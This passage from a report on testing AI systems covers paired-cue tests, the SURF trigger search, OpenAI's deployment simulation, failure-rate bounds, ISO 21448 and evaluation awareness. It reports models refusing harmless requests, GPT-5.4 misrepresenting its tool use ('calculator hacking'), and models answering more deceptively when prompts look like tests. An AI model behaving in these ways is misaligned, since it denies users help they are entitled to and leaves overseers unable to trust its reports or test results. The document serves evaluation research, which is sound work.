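Published tests of evaluation awareness include similar controls. Burnat and Davidson added a neutral version of each prompt and several paraphrases. Garg and colleagues used both a sentence and a machine-style tag to state that a conversation was a safety evaluation, which helps separate the effect of the information from that of its format.

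Testing a single pair of prompts can easily miss a fault. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in about 60 different wordings, 20 times each. It answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error.

They also restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The restyling had little effect on another model, Qwen2-7B, so the restyled questions were probably no harder than the originals.

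### Conflicting cues and moments of change

If two cues almost always agree in ordinary data, testers have to create cases where they conflict. For a driverless car, they can combine a red or green light with a police officer who signals stop or go. When the light and the officer agree, the car does the right thing whichever it follows, so only the conflicting combinations show whether the car gives the officer's signal priority.

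Tests at moments of change start shortly before the context changes and continue until the system has settled. Testers can hide the cue at the critical moment, as passing traffic hid the officer from the Waymo car in Austin. They should also test the return to normal behaviour, where that car failed. For an agent on a long task, testers can start from a saved transcript, as in the replays of the 2026 security tests.

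Each type of change needs its own test result. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* notes that mistaking level walking for climbing a ramp may do little harm, because a powered leg moves similarly in both. Confusing level walking with going downstairs could cause a fall, so a developer would learn little about safety from an average over the two.

### Searching for triggers that nobody suspected

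A developer can run a paired-cue test only on a cue they have thought of. Murray and colleagues built SURF to find other cues. They started from how developers assemble post-training data, the examples that turn a basic language model into an assistant. The data come from many separate collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If one collection also has an unusual format or vocabulary, the model can learn to treat that as a signal for the behaviour. The researchers call this chunky post-training. It resembles conditional misalignment, except that the behaviour is usually acceptable in the context it was meant for.

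Tülu 3's training data are public, so the researchers could trace some of its faults to them with a second tool, TURF. For example, the model sometimes responded with code to formally worded requests that had nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in one collection of coding problems.

Another collection contains about 250 examples that correct false claims, such as "James Watt invented the aeroplane". Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples about real inventions, rejected fewer true claims. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the data caused the fault.

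SURF begins with a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt features taken from Tülu 3's training data. A feature might be a technical subject or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. The search then repeats these steps:

1. SURF picks up to five features at random, and a language model writes a prompt that combines them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
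2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
5. In the next round, SURF picks features in proportion to their weights.

Suppose it has kept two prompts. One combined finance with the programming language PHP and scored 90. The other combined finance with a formal tone and scored 70. Finance then has a weight of 160 (90 + 70), PHP 90 and formal tone 70, so finance would make up half of the next picks.

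The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each search tends to settle on different features. SURF needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose training data are secret. For each set of searches, the table shows the share of the 75 prompts that produced the fault.

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
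|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring other needs, such as distress | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Unnecessary code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unnecessary mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

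Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. GPT-5.1 turned a list of things to do in different weather into a computer program.

These percentages measure how successful the search was, and ordinary users would meet the faults far less often. But the faults often recurred when the prompts were reworded. The researchers reworded each of the 45 best prompts from each search 20 times and collected 100 answers to each version. In most searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of per cent.

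A low figure is harder to interpret because the search may have missed some faults. The tests also covered only single messages, mostly without a system prompt. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them, so developers should run the search on the product as users will receive it.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

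SURF can find a fault but can't estimate how often it will occur in use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for estimating this frequency. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information. It then cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.

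Automated graders then check the replies for known faults, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content, such as hate and extremism, over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

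Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed to 20 versus 16 correct predictions out of 27.

The forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would lie about its use of tools in 198 of 100,000 replies, up from 65 for the previous model. The real figure was 207.

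The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer estimate.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and a planned statistical test did not support the hypothesis that it was more accurate. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better there, coming closer in 8. Developers most need a warning about these large changes, although they can't know in advance which categories will have them.

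To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation, because neither the model nor the users' requests had changed. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the simulation's errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

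Agents are harder to simulate because their next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a third model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, it did so 11.6% of the time.

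The method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It may also miss faults that appear only when a new tool changes what users ask for, because the old conversations contain no such requests. And it generates only one reply per conversation, so it wouldn't show a wrong guess growing stronger over many turns.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For ordinary chat, the forecasts from this data were less accurate than those made from private conversations but still informative. They were much worse for faults connected with agents' work.

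OpenAI's categories mostly describe bad replies, whatever caused them. A developer could grade the same replies for needless refusals or other signs of a false switch.

### How much a clean test proves

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

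After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million conversations a day. A developer would need three million trials without a failure to lower this upper limit to one in a million.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials are 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, they provide a lot of information about those prompts but little about others. For the share of prompts that cause failures, *n* is only 30 and the bound is 10%. A grader that catches half of the failures doubles the bound.

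A test can detect missed switches only in trials where the context called for a switch. If that context occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three examples. There is about a 5% chance that the sample would contain none, in which case a system that always missed the switch would pass.

### What ISO 21448 asks of carmakers

Carmakers use the same calculation for systems that can cause harm without any component failing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers this problem in ISO 21448. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake on a motorway. The standard's term for the circumstances that cause such a mistake is "triggering condition". Cruise's 2023 crash was similar because the car's hardware and software had worked as designed. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, and a separate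 standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's requirements. A carmaker must identify the dangerous things the system might do, set a limit on the remaining risk, and search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, it must change the design. It then tests the system in known dangerous situations and gathers evidence about unknown ones, for instance through long road tests. Before release it must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and afterwards it must monitor the cars in use.

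The standard's example for emergency braking limits false activations to the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. If that rate were one per million kilometres, then by the formula above the carmaker would have to drive three million kilometres without a false activation. If one occurred, the system would fail the test. The carmaker couldn't keep driving until the average improved, because this would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

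A carmaker can shorten the test by counting a more frequent event that comes before the failure. If one in 100 false predictions of a collision leads to braking, the limit becomes one false prediction per 10,000 kilometres, and 30,000 kilometres without one would be enough. But the carmaker needs separate evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which may change with the next version of the software. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

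### When the system recognises the test

A test is also a context that a system may recognise, and this evaluation awareness can make the test's results a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes many of the usual signs of a test.

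Recognising a test may also make a model look less safe. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test-like prompts to resemble real use. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25% and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13%, so the models had looked worse on the original tests. The cause is uncertain, because rewriting a prompt can change more than its resemblance to a test.

The 3/*n* bound does not correct for any of this. If a model recognises all 3,000 trials as tests, a result with no failures bounds its failure rate in tests but not in use. Developers can check whether its behaviour differs between the two with a paired-cue test that varies whether the situation looks like a test.
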